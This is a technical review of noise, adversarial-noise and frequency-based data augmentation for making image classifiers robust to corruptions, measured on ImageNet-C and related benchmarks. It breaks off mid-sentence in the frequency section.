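# Noise, style-transfer and frequency-domain augmentation for robust image recognition

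## What problem do these augmentations address, and how is success measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "toucan" or "strawberry". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled photographs. They do well on new photographs that resemble the training examples, but often much worse on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures, or on drawings. One of the main remedies is data augmentation, in which developers randomly alter the training images so that the network learns from a wider range of pictures than the original collection.

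Image classifiers can make far more errors on corrupted images than on clean ones. Corruptions such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression degrade a picture but leave its content recognisable. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that models of that time had an error rate of 22% on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 64% on corrupted copies of those test images.

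### Distribution shift

Training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's prediction f(X) for an image X departs from the correct label Y, so training looks for the θ that minimises

E[ L(f(X), Y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels from the training distribution. A low value promises good results on new images from that same distribution. It promises nothing about images from elsewhere, and a change of distribution between training and use goes by the name of distribution shift. Corruptions cause the kind that Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, call covariate shift: the images change, but the relation between image and label does not. A toucan in fog is still a toucan.

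Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, write down what one would want to minimise instead:

E over h of E[ L(f(h(X)), Y) ],

where h is a corruption picked at random. Ordinary training covers only the case in which h does nothing. A network that fails on every foggy picture pays no penalty for it.

That explains why networks can fail, but not why they fail so often. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest that perhaps the simplest explanation is that nothing in training requires networks to be robust. Photographs contain many cues that correlate with the label, and training rewards the use of any of them, even fragile ones. They cite a set of handwritten digits altered so that the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A network trained on these images performs poorly when that pixel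 is removed.

Ordinary photographs have subtler cues of this sort. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on pictures containing only the finest detail, and the models still got more than 50% right, although people can see almost nothing in such pictures. When the pictures contained only smooth blobs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%. Fine detail is evidently useful for the task, but noise and blur damage it more than any other part of a picture.

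### What augmentation does about it

Nearly every image classifier trains with some augmentation, usually random cropping and left-right flipping. Each time training uses an image X, the program applies a random change g and keeps the label. Training minimises the network's average loss over the altered images g(X), in the hope that g will be an adequate substitute for whatever corruption h appears later.

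Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) argue in *PRIME* against the obvious choice of g, the set of corruptions the model should withstand, because the range of possible corruptions is too large to cover and nobody has formally described it. There is also evidence that networks memorise the particular changes they train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite a 2016 finding that fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

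Training on a variety of corruptions seems to help networks handle ones they haven't seen. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of a set of corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test this way. For glass blur, which mimics the view through frosted glass, it rose from 57% to 85%. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, since the training set still included close relatives of most of the missing corruptions (three other blurs, in the case of glass blur). But they help explain why the field moved towards augmentations that are diverse without copying the test corruptions.

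### The test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruption types to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the test images of two smaller collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, with 10 and 100 classes. Training models for these sets takes little compute, so many methods are tested on them first.

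The test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types and ask researchers who do to disclose it. They also supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise, for tuning a method before the real test. Researchers differ on which training augmentations are acceptable. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 types, so a network trained with it has an advantage on that corruption and probably on the other two types of noise.

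ImageNet-R tests a different kind of shift, from photographs to other depictions of objects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of 30,000 renditions from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. Most came from the photo site Flickr, through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators selected the correct images, and graduate students rechecked the labels. ImageNet's creators told their annotators to accept only photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet alone has been trained on few images like these. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network usually used for testing in this field, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-R scores are plain error rates or accuracies, so they are easier to interpret than ImageNet-C scores.

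ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R date from a time when most models were trained on ImageNet alone, and larger training sets have changed what the scores mean. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 91.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R for a simple classifier on top of a very large pretrained network. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on web images against unfamiliar corruptions, because those images already include blur, noise and JPEG damage. A high score may show only that the model was trained on images with similar corruptions.

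Corruptions still harm such models, though. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that glass blur cuts the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on a large pretrained model by 9.4%. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested nine recent models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, mild glass blur lowered their scores by about 8 percentage points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Most augmentation studies still train networks on ImageNet or CIFAR alone, so the tests still measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen. They may not predict performance on other kinds of shift.

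### Mean corruption error

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference model before averaging. For one corruption type c,

CE(c) = 100 × (sum of the model's errors at the five severities) / (sum of the reference model's errors at the five severities),

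and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Suppose there were only two types. A model has an average error of 40% on fog and 60% on noise, and the reference model has 80% and 75%. The ratios are 40/80 = 50 and 60/75 = 80, and the mCE is 65. The model's plain average error is 50%, so an mCE of 65 does not mean that 65% of the answers are wrong.

mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by a reference model's error, which can produce odd results when the reference error is small. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77% to 83%, but its mCE only fell from 100 to 98. Their reference model made few errors on fog and contrast, so errors there weigh heavily in mCE. The error on fog rose from 10% to 28%, which counts as a ratio of 280 and offsets large gains on noise.

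The mCE also improves when a model becomes more accurate overall. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet (2012), but its error on clean images is also lower, at 23.9% compared with 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing, so that it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100.

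A more practical problem is that papers divide by the error rates of different baseline models. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet but added that "any baseline will do", and other papers have used other models.

| Work | Test set | Reference for the division | Score of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | ImageNet-C | AlexNet | 76.7 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (AugMix) | ImageNet-C | AlexNet | 80.6 |
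| Hendrycks and colleagues (AugMix) | CIFAR-10-C | none, plain error | 26.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | their own ordinary model | 100 |
| Modas and colleagues | 100-class subset of ImageNet-C | their own ordinary model | 100 |

The first two rows differ by almost four points, even though they share a test set, a reference and a network design. The choice of corruptions can also vary. The 15 types in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost.

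The reported mCE of AugMix, a popular augmentation, varies between papers. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it is 68.4 in the original paper, 65.3 in the comparison by Modas and colleagues and 72.8 in the one by Yang and colleagues, all apparently on the AlexNet scale. The gains over ordinary training in the same paper are 12.2, 11.4 and 3.9 points, respectively. mCE figures are therefore comparable only within one paper, and even there it is worth checking what the reference was.

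### Frequencies

Much of the reasoning about these methods concerns image frequencies. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing and direction. For a grid of M by N pixel values X(m, n), the entry for the wave with frequencies u and v is

F(u, v) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

with the sum running over all pixels. Each entry is a complex number. Its size is the wave's amplitude, which measures how strong the wave is in the picture, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the stripes fall. If one slides the whole picture sideways and lets the part that drops off one edge come back in at the other, every amplitude stays the same and only the phases change. The transform loses nothing, and an inverse transform recovers the picture.

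Low frequencies are widely spaced waves that make up an image's broad areas of light and colour. High frequencies are closely spaced waves that make up fine detail, and the highest alternate from one pixel to the next. Natural photographs hold most of their energy (the squared amplitudes) in the low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues show by averaging the spectra of CIFAR-10 images. They also add single waves to test images to find which frequencies cause a model to make errors, and chart the errors as a Fourier heat map.

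### Feature maps and adversarial perturbations

Some augmentations change what the network computes from an image rather than the image itself. A colour image is a stack of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 passes this stack through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a new channel with high values wherever its pattern occurs. A layer's output channels together form its feature map. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns the three colour channels into 64.

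An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes for one particular image in order to make the classifier fail. Corruptions are different in that they take no account of the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast as one between average-case performance under corruptions and worst-case performance under small changes made to fit the classifier. Adversarial training uses the worst case as an augmentation. For each training image the program searches for the perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that raises the loss most, and then trains on the result:

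minimise over θ: E[ max over δ no larger than ε of L(f(X + δ), Y) ].

A typical limit lets no pixel value change by more than 4/255 of its full range. The search tends to make training about ten times slower.

### AugMix and the consistency loss

AugMix makes three altered copies of an image, each through a chain of one to three random operations such as rotation or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), and blends the copies with one another and with the original in random proportions. It also adds a consistency loss, a term that penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and for two such blends. The full loss is

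L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂),

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the three versions, y is the label and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average, and is zero when they agree. In the AugMix paper's CIFAR-10-C tests of a Wide ResNet, a broader relative of ResNet-50, blending alone brought the error down from 26.9% to 13.1%, and the consistency loss took it to 11.2%. It can be added to other augmentations too, so a comparison in which only one method has it is not quite fair.

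### The families of methods

Noise methods add random values to the pixels, either from a fixed normal distribution or from one that a second network learns in order to fool the classifier. Stylization keeps the layout of a photograph but gives it the texture and colours of another picture, often a painting. A related approach blends the mean and standard deviation of each channel inside the network with those of a different image. Network-perturbation augmentation sends photographs through an image-to-image network with altered weights or activations and trains the classifier on the distorted copies. Fourier methods change the amplitudes or phases of an image's waves. PRIME, the method of Modas and colleagues, blends random filters, warps and colour changes much as AugMix blends its operations.

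## How should noise be added in training, and does noise learned to fool the model work better?

Gaussian noise training is the simplest of these methods. Each time training uses an image, the program adds an independent random number to every colour value of every pixel and keeps the label. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. At σ = 0.1 a photograph looks grainy, and at σ = 0.5 most of its fine detail is gone. Training minimises

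E[ L(f(clip(X + δ)), Y) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where N(0, σ²I) stands for noise of this kind and clip moves any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.

### What the noise penalises

For weak noise, a Taylor expansion shows what this objective asks of the network. Ignore the clipping and write L(X) for the loss on image X. Near X,

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + δᵀ∇L(X) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient ∇L(X) lists how fast the loss changes with each colour value. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how those rates themselves change. Now average over the noise. The gradient term disappears, because each δᵢ is zero on average. The last term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of values. The values are independent, so δᵢδⱼ averages σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, and only the diagonal of H survives:

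E[ L(X + δ) ] ≈ L(X) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H),

where the trace, Tr(H), is the sum of that diagonal.

Noise training therefore adds a penalty on curvature. A steady slope adds no penalty, because noise lowers the loss as often as it raises it. The penalty is large when the clean image sits at the bottom of a narrow valley, where noise in any direction raises the loss sharply. In a network such as ResNet-50, whose class scores are piecewise linear in the pixel values, and with the usual cross-entropy loss, a pixel contributes most to the penalty when a small change in it would raise the score of one plausible class and lower that of another.

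The penalty depends on the type of noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) applies the same expansion to impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully dark or fully bright. Impulse noise pulls pixels towards mid-grey on average, so the gradient term does not average to zero and training also penalises slope, most strongly at very dark and very bright pixels.

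The expansion holds only for small δ, but the noise that works best in practice is not small. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested the small-noise account by penalising the size of the gradient, as noise training effectively does when σ is tiny. This raised a small ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 78.3%, while well-tuned noise raised it to 85.0%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something the expansion leaves out.

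### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer a geometric account that does not need weak noise. Think of an image as a point in a space with one axis per colour value, which makes 3,072 axes for a CIFAR-10 picture. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many axes there are. The network errs when this number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ), and so

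d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ = 0.1, a 1% error rate on noisy copies of an image implies that the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of σ√n, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

The formula fits real boundaries fairly well, even though they are not flat. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies of each test image were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. They also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and a flat boundary reaches this maximum.

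Errors in noise and adversarial errors are closely related, so training against either should help with both. But eliminating errors in noise is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 that reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The formula also does not cover blur or fog, which change an image very differently from independent noise.

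### Why early noise training transferred poorly

Early attempts to use noise against other corruptions were discouraging. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on fixed sets of corruptions and found that this did not generally help with others, although they used much stronger noise than later researchers. Ford and colleagues trained InceptionV3, another convolutional network, from scratch with noise on every image, drawing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 each time. Its accuracy on the published ImageNet-C images rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%.

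Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results with a different method. They fine-tuned a conventionally pretrained ResNet-50 at a low learning rate. Training from scratch gave worse results. They added noise to only half the images in each batch, the group of images used in one training step. They also tuned σ and settled on a single value of 0.5.

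Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of the ImageNet-C gain comes from training on one of the test corruptions, and the three noise types account for about six of the ten points. On the other corruptions, which the network had not seen in training, accuracy still rose substantially, from 42.3% to 47.1%. This gain varied by corruption. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression, but did not change on brightness and fell slightly on fog.

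The noise level matters a good deal. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of the five noise levels used in ImageNet-C. It did better on the benchmark's Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but worse on corruptions other than noise (45.2% against 47.1%). Matching the test noise evidently improves the score on that noise but reduces transfer to other corruptions. They chose these settings by their ImageNet-C scores, which inflates the results a little.

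Speckle noise, which is stronger where the picture is brighter, is a fairer test because it is not among the 15 test corruptions. Training with it for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) brought the ResNet-50 to 46.4% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for training on stylized images. But speckle noise is similar to the three noises in the test, and on the other 12 corruptions it improved accuracy by only about two points.

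#### Keeping half the images clean

Kireev and colleagues found a likely reason why clean images help so much. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise of a given σ has almost the same length every time, so the noisy copies of an image all lie near the surface of a sphere around it. Training on them alone does not control what the network does inside the sphere, including at the centre, where the clean image is. When they trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 added to every image, its loss was lowest for test noise of about that strength and higher for weaker noise, an effect they call σ-overfitting. Mixing in clean images largely prevents this, because the network then also trains on the centre of the sphere.

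Their CIFAR-10 results show how much this affects transfer. The last two columns average the results over the three noise types and the twelve other corruptions, respectively.

| Training (Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | Clean | Noise types | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Noise on every image, σ = 0.05 | 92.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Noise on half the images, σ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% |
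| Adversarial training, small perturbations | 93.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

When noise is added to every training image, the benefit does not transfer to other corruptions, and accuracy on them is slightly lower than after ordinary training. When noise is added to half the images, it rises by almost four points. Accuracy on blur changes most. On motion blur, it is 79.1% after ordinary training, 72.0% with noise on every image and 82.2% with noise on half. Researchers who added noise to every image in an early study could easily have concluded that training with noise improves accuracy only on noisy images.

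On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap is even wider. Adding noise to every image lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the best σ tested, while adding it to half the images raised accuracy to 55.2%. Leaving half the images clean only partly fixed the problem, however. The resulting network still had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45, and its accuracy on clean images dropped from 86.6% to 83.8%.

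#### A second look at the InceptionV3 results

Rusak and colleagues repeated Ford and colleagues' experiment on InceptionV3 with their own recipe and σ = 0.4. Clean images may not explain all of the difference between the two teams' results. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, the gains over each team's own baseline are similar and work out at 4.0 points for Ford and colleagues and 4.9 for Rusak and colleagues. On the three noise types, the gains are about 4 points for Ford and colleagues and about 20 for Rusak and colleagues.

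Ford and colleagues' network scored poorly on noise because of how it was tested. ImageNet-C is distributed as JPEG files, and JPEG compression subtly alters the noise. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead, their network's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training. On the strongest Gaussian noise, it scored 57% in memory and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. The network had learned to handle one exact kind of noise. Rusak and colleagues' network scored about 61% on the compressed files, so their training method produced a more general tolerance of noise. Its advantage on blur, weather and digital corruptions was modest.

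#### Other ways to limit the damage

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, also compared noise on every image with noise on half, using a small ResNet and 200 ImageNet classes. Noise on every image gave the best result at the noise level they considered realistic (σ = 0.05), but badly chosen settings made the network forget much of what it knew about clean images. They recommend a consistency loss instead, much like the one in AugMix but with a single noisy copy in place of the two blends:

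L(f(X), Y) + α · KL( f(X) ‖ f(X + δ) ),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second prediction departs from the first, and α sets the weight. This peaked slightly lower than noise on every image but was much less sensitive to its settings.

Adding noise to a small share of the training images can be enough if noise is the only concern. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that making as little as 5% of the training data noisy greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images. Noise with σ = 0.5 raised the loss on clean images, especially when much of the training data had it, and σ = 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance. The best σ found for ImageNet is therefore too strong for CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that larger photographs have many more neighbouring pixels showing the same thing,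 and a network can average over them to reduce the effect of the noise.

### Adversarial noise training

If the choice of noise matters, an obvious next step is to let the training process find the most harmful noise. Rusak and colleagues do this in adversarial noise training (ANT), in which a second network, the generator, produces the noise. The generator never receives the image. It learns one distribution of noise that causes errors across the whole training set, whereas adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every picture. The objective is

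min over θ, max over φ: E[ L(f(clip(X + δ)), Y) ], with δ = g(z) and ‖δ‖ = ε,

where g is the generator, φ its parameters, z ordinary Gaussian noise and ‖δ‖ the length of the perturbation.

The generator has four layers of 1x1 convolutions, which are filters that cover only one pixel, and fewer than 1,000 parameters. Each pixel's noise depends only on that pixel's random input, so the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, like Gaussian noise, but its values can follow almost any distribution. The generator starts out producing Gaussian noise.

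Without a limit on the noise, the generator could fool the model by adding enough to hide the image. The program therefore rescales each noise sample to a norm of ε = 135, the average norm of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping, so the generator can change only the shape of the noise distribution.

For 80 epochs, the program alternates between updating the noise generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch has no added noise.

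A classifier that trains only against the latest noise can forget how to handle earlier kinds, so training also replays older noise. The program regularly saves the generator, and 20% of each batch gets noise from one of the saved versions. Another 30% gets noise from the current generator.

A generator can also get stuck on one type of noise. To prevent this, Rusak and colleagues train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier three times per epoch and replace the old one with it. They describe this step as crucial but give no figures for training without it.

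Snow and rain leave marks larger than a pixel, so the 3x3 variant of the noise generator replaces one layer's 1x1 filters with 3x3 filters. Neighbouring pixels can then share noise, which produces small blotches and streaks. Because this generator can corrupt images in more ways, its limit is lower, at ε = 70.

#### Does learned noise work better?

The learned noise is very effective as an attack. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a noise vector had to be before the network misclassified the median test image. For an ordinary ResNet-50, this length was 39.0 with Gaussian noise (roughly σ = 0.1) and about 16 with learned noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised these figures to 74.8 and 31.8, and adversarial noise training (ANT) raised them to 136.7 and 95.4. A network trained with ANT therefore tolerates far more Gaussian noise than one trained on Gaussian noise.

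Very little of that carries over to other corruptions:

| Training (Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50) | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, 1x1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT, 1x1, no replay | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| ANT, 3x3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Stylized images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
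| ANT, 1x1, and stylized images | 74.9% | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| ANT, 3x3, and stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

On corruptions other than noise, ANT beats plain Gaussian noise by 0.6 points. Rusak and colleagues found that the score varied by about as much, from 47.0% to 47.7%, when they changed the generator's depth from two to five layers. A one-layer generator scored 46.6%, roughly level with Gaussian noise. That makes sense because one layer can only mix and shift its Gaussian inputs, so its output is still Gaussian.

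Without replay, ANT does slightly worse than Gaussian noise on both measures. Training against the current worst noise is apparently no better than training against a sensible fixed noise, and ANT's small advantage comes from the variety of noises that the classifier trains on and must stay robust to.

The 3x3 variant improved accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, as intended, but lowered it slightly elsewhere. Rusak and colleagues argue that its ImageNet-C score is fair because its blotchy noise differs enough from the test noises. Kireev and colleagues disagree because the generator has a direct connection from input to output that lets some plain Gaussian noise through. Their caution seems justified, since the network reached 65% accuracy on Gaussian noise, about the same as with the 1x1 generator.

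Adding stylized images helps more than any refinement of the noise. Rusak and colleagues did this with batches of 25% clean, 30% stylized and 45% noisy images. Their best combination, which used learned noise (ANT), averaged 50.6% accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise, three and a half points more than Gaussian noise alone. But the learned noise seems to contribute little to this gain, because stylized images with ordinary Gaussian noise average about 50.5% on the same corruptions. The two networks differ only on noise, where the one trained with ANT is about five points more accurate. AugMix is almost as accurate on the other twelve corruptions, and its accuracy on clean images is more than three points higher.

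On MNIST-C, a corrupted set of handwritten digits, ANT and Gaussian noise tied at 92.4%. Kireev and colleagues found a larger advantage for the 3x3 variant on ImageNet-100, where it scored 57.7% against 55.2% for noise on half the images. They fine-tuned the ANT network from an ordinary one but trained the other network from scratch, so some of that gap may come from fine-tuning. Overall, learned noise is worth the added complexity mainly for users who expect noisy images. For other corruptions, plain Gaussian noise with a well-chosen σ does nearly as well.

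### Does adversarial training help against corruptions?

Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training, which seems the natural extension of ANT, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C. They tested two ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained. The ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, against 39.2% with ordinary training, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 35.0%, against 45.0%. Accuracy fell most on fog and contrast, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

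Kireev and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 83.4%, and it improved the average for each of the four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Among the 15 individual corruptions, however, accuracy fell on fog, contrast and, by a small margin, brightness.

The two studies differ in the size of the perturbations, the way they measure size, and the images.

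The size of the perturbations explains most of the harm from adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues tested existing networks whose perturbation limit, ε, had been chosen to withstand attacks, while Kireev and colleagues tuned it for corruptions. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% when no colour value could change by more than 1/255. At the more usual limit of 8/255 it was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes the same pattern, with accuracy on almost all corruptions falling once ε passes 1 or 2 (presumably in 255ths). Larger perturbations reduce clean accuracy, and a network that does worse on clean images usually does worse on corrupted ones. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested had lost about 15 points of clean accuracy.

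No single size of training noise works best for every corruption. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on impulse noise was highest when the limit on that training noise was ten times the best limit for frost.

The choice of **norm**, which measures the size of the perturbation, matters less. Adversarial training can limit either the largest change to any one value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm). With the best limit for each, ℓ2 beat ℓ∞ by 0.7 points on both CIFAR-10-C and the corrupted ImageNet-100 images.

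**The dataset** makes a large difference. The 8.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.9 points on ImageNet-100, from 47.5% to 48.4%, even though Kireev and colleagues tuned the perturbation limit there too. They did not run the full ImageNet because searching so many settings would have taken too much computation. Perturbation size can explain the ten-point loss that Rusak and colleagues saw, but these results give little reason to expect that a better size would have produced a large gain.

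The best ℓ2 limit on these perturbations for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 2.2. Ford and colleagues' formula helps explain why training with such small perturbations works. If a flat boundary lies 0.1 from an image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.043 causes errors 1% of the time, and in 3,072 dimensions such noise has a length of about 2.4. Moving the nearest error slightly farther from the image therefore protects against much longer random perturbations.

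Training with noise also improved robustness to adversarial attacks, as Ford and colleagues expected. Under very weak ℓ2 attacks, Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 kept 41.1% accuracy, compared with 49.0% after Gaussian noise training and 50.1% after adversarial noise training (ANT). An adversarially trained network kept 58.1%.

Kireev and colleagues present adversarial training as better than Gaussian noise, which is true when noise is added to every training image. When noise is added to only half the images, the two methods tie on corruptions other than noise, at 83.8% and 83.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to half the images does much better overall than adversarial training. Adversarial training has the advantage of using none of the test corruptions. Because the perturbations are so small, a single search step is enough, and training took 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10 instead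 of 0.8.

Adversarial training can also improve other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, which perturbs the feature maps inside the network as well as the image. Alone, it reached 48.8% accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Adding it to AugMix with its consistency loss raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1%, and adding it to ANT raised accuracy from 57.7% to 58.3%.

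### Results from 2026

Recent work extends noise training to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with one noisy epoch for every five clean ones. Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's mCE from 69.5 to 66.1, and its mCE excluding noise corruptions from 67.2 to 64.3. Impulse noise helped the transformer less. The ResNet-50 improved more with impulse noise, which lowered its mCE from 89.1 to 87.3, than with Gaussian noise, which lowered it to 88.2.

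These gains are small for the ResNet-50 compared with those in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, where Gaussian noise lowered its mCE from 77 to 64. The scores are not directly comparable, but Wiemann and colleagues used noise far more sparingly and scaled down the updates from noisy epochs, which probably accounts for much of the difference. They suggest that impulse noise suits convolutional networks because it stops them from relying on individual pixels, while Gaussian noise makes transformers rely more on local detail. This remains a guess, because their only evidence is a few maps of which parts of an image the networks use. There is firmer evidence that noise still helps on top of AugMix, where adding Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's mCE from 62.4 to 60.8.

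Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried shaping the noise to fit a particular corruption. They recorded how a corruption changed the activations in one layer of a small network, then retrained the later layers with random noise that varied in the same directions. On clothing pictures with fairly strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with shaped noise, 29% with unshaped noise of the same strength and 30% with none. Noise fitted to one natural change gave little or no protection against most others, though noise fitted to one adversarial attack also protected against other attacks. The networks and images were very small, but the result fits those with ImageNet-C's own noise levels, where matching one corruption more closely also worsened performance on the rest.

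## Which image frequencies does a noise-trained model stop relying on?

Noise training raises accuracy on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, but it does little for accuracy on fog and often lowers it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network relying less on high frequencies, which carry a picture's fine detail, and more on low frequencies, which carry its broad areas of light and colour. Corruptions that mainly alter fine detail would then do less damage, while those that alter the broad areas would do more. Most of their experiments support this explanation, but one contradicts it.

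### Why noise hides fine detail first

Gaussian noise has the same expected energy at every frequency. Write δ(m, n) for the noise at pixel (m, n) and N(u, v) for its Fourier transform. Multiplying out |N(u, v)|² gives one term for every pair of pixels. Because the noise is independent, only the MN terms that pair a pixel with itself survive the averaging, at σ² each, and so

E|N(u, v)|² = MNσ²,

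whatever u and v are.

The energy of a photograph, by contrast, falls steeply with frequency. *Stochastic Frequency Masking to Improve Super-Resolution and Denoising Networks* (2020) approximates it as 1/f^α, where f is the frequency, and uses α = 2 for a natural image. With α = 2, the ratio of image energy to noise energy is

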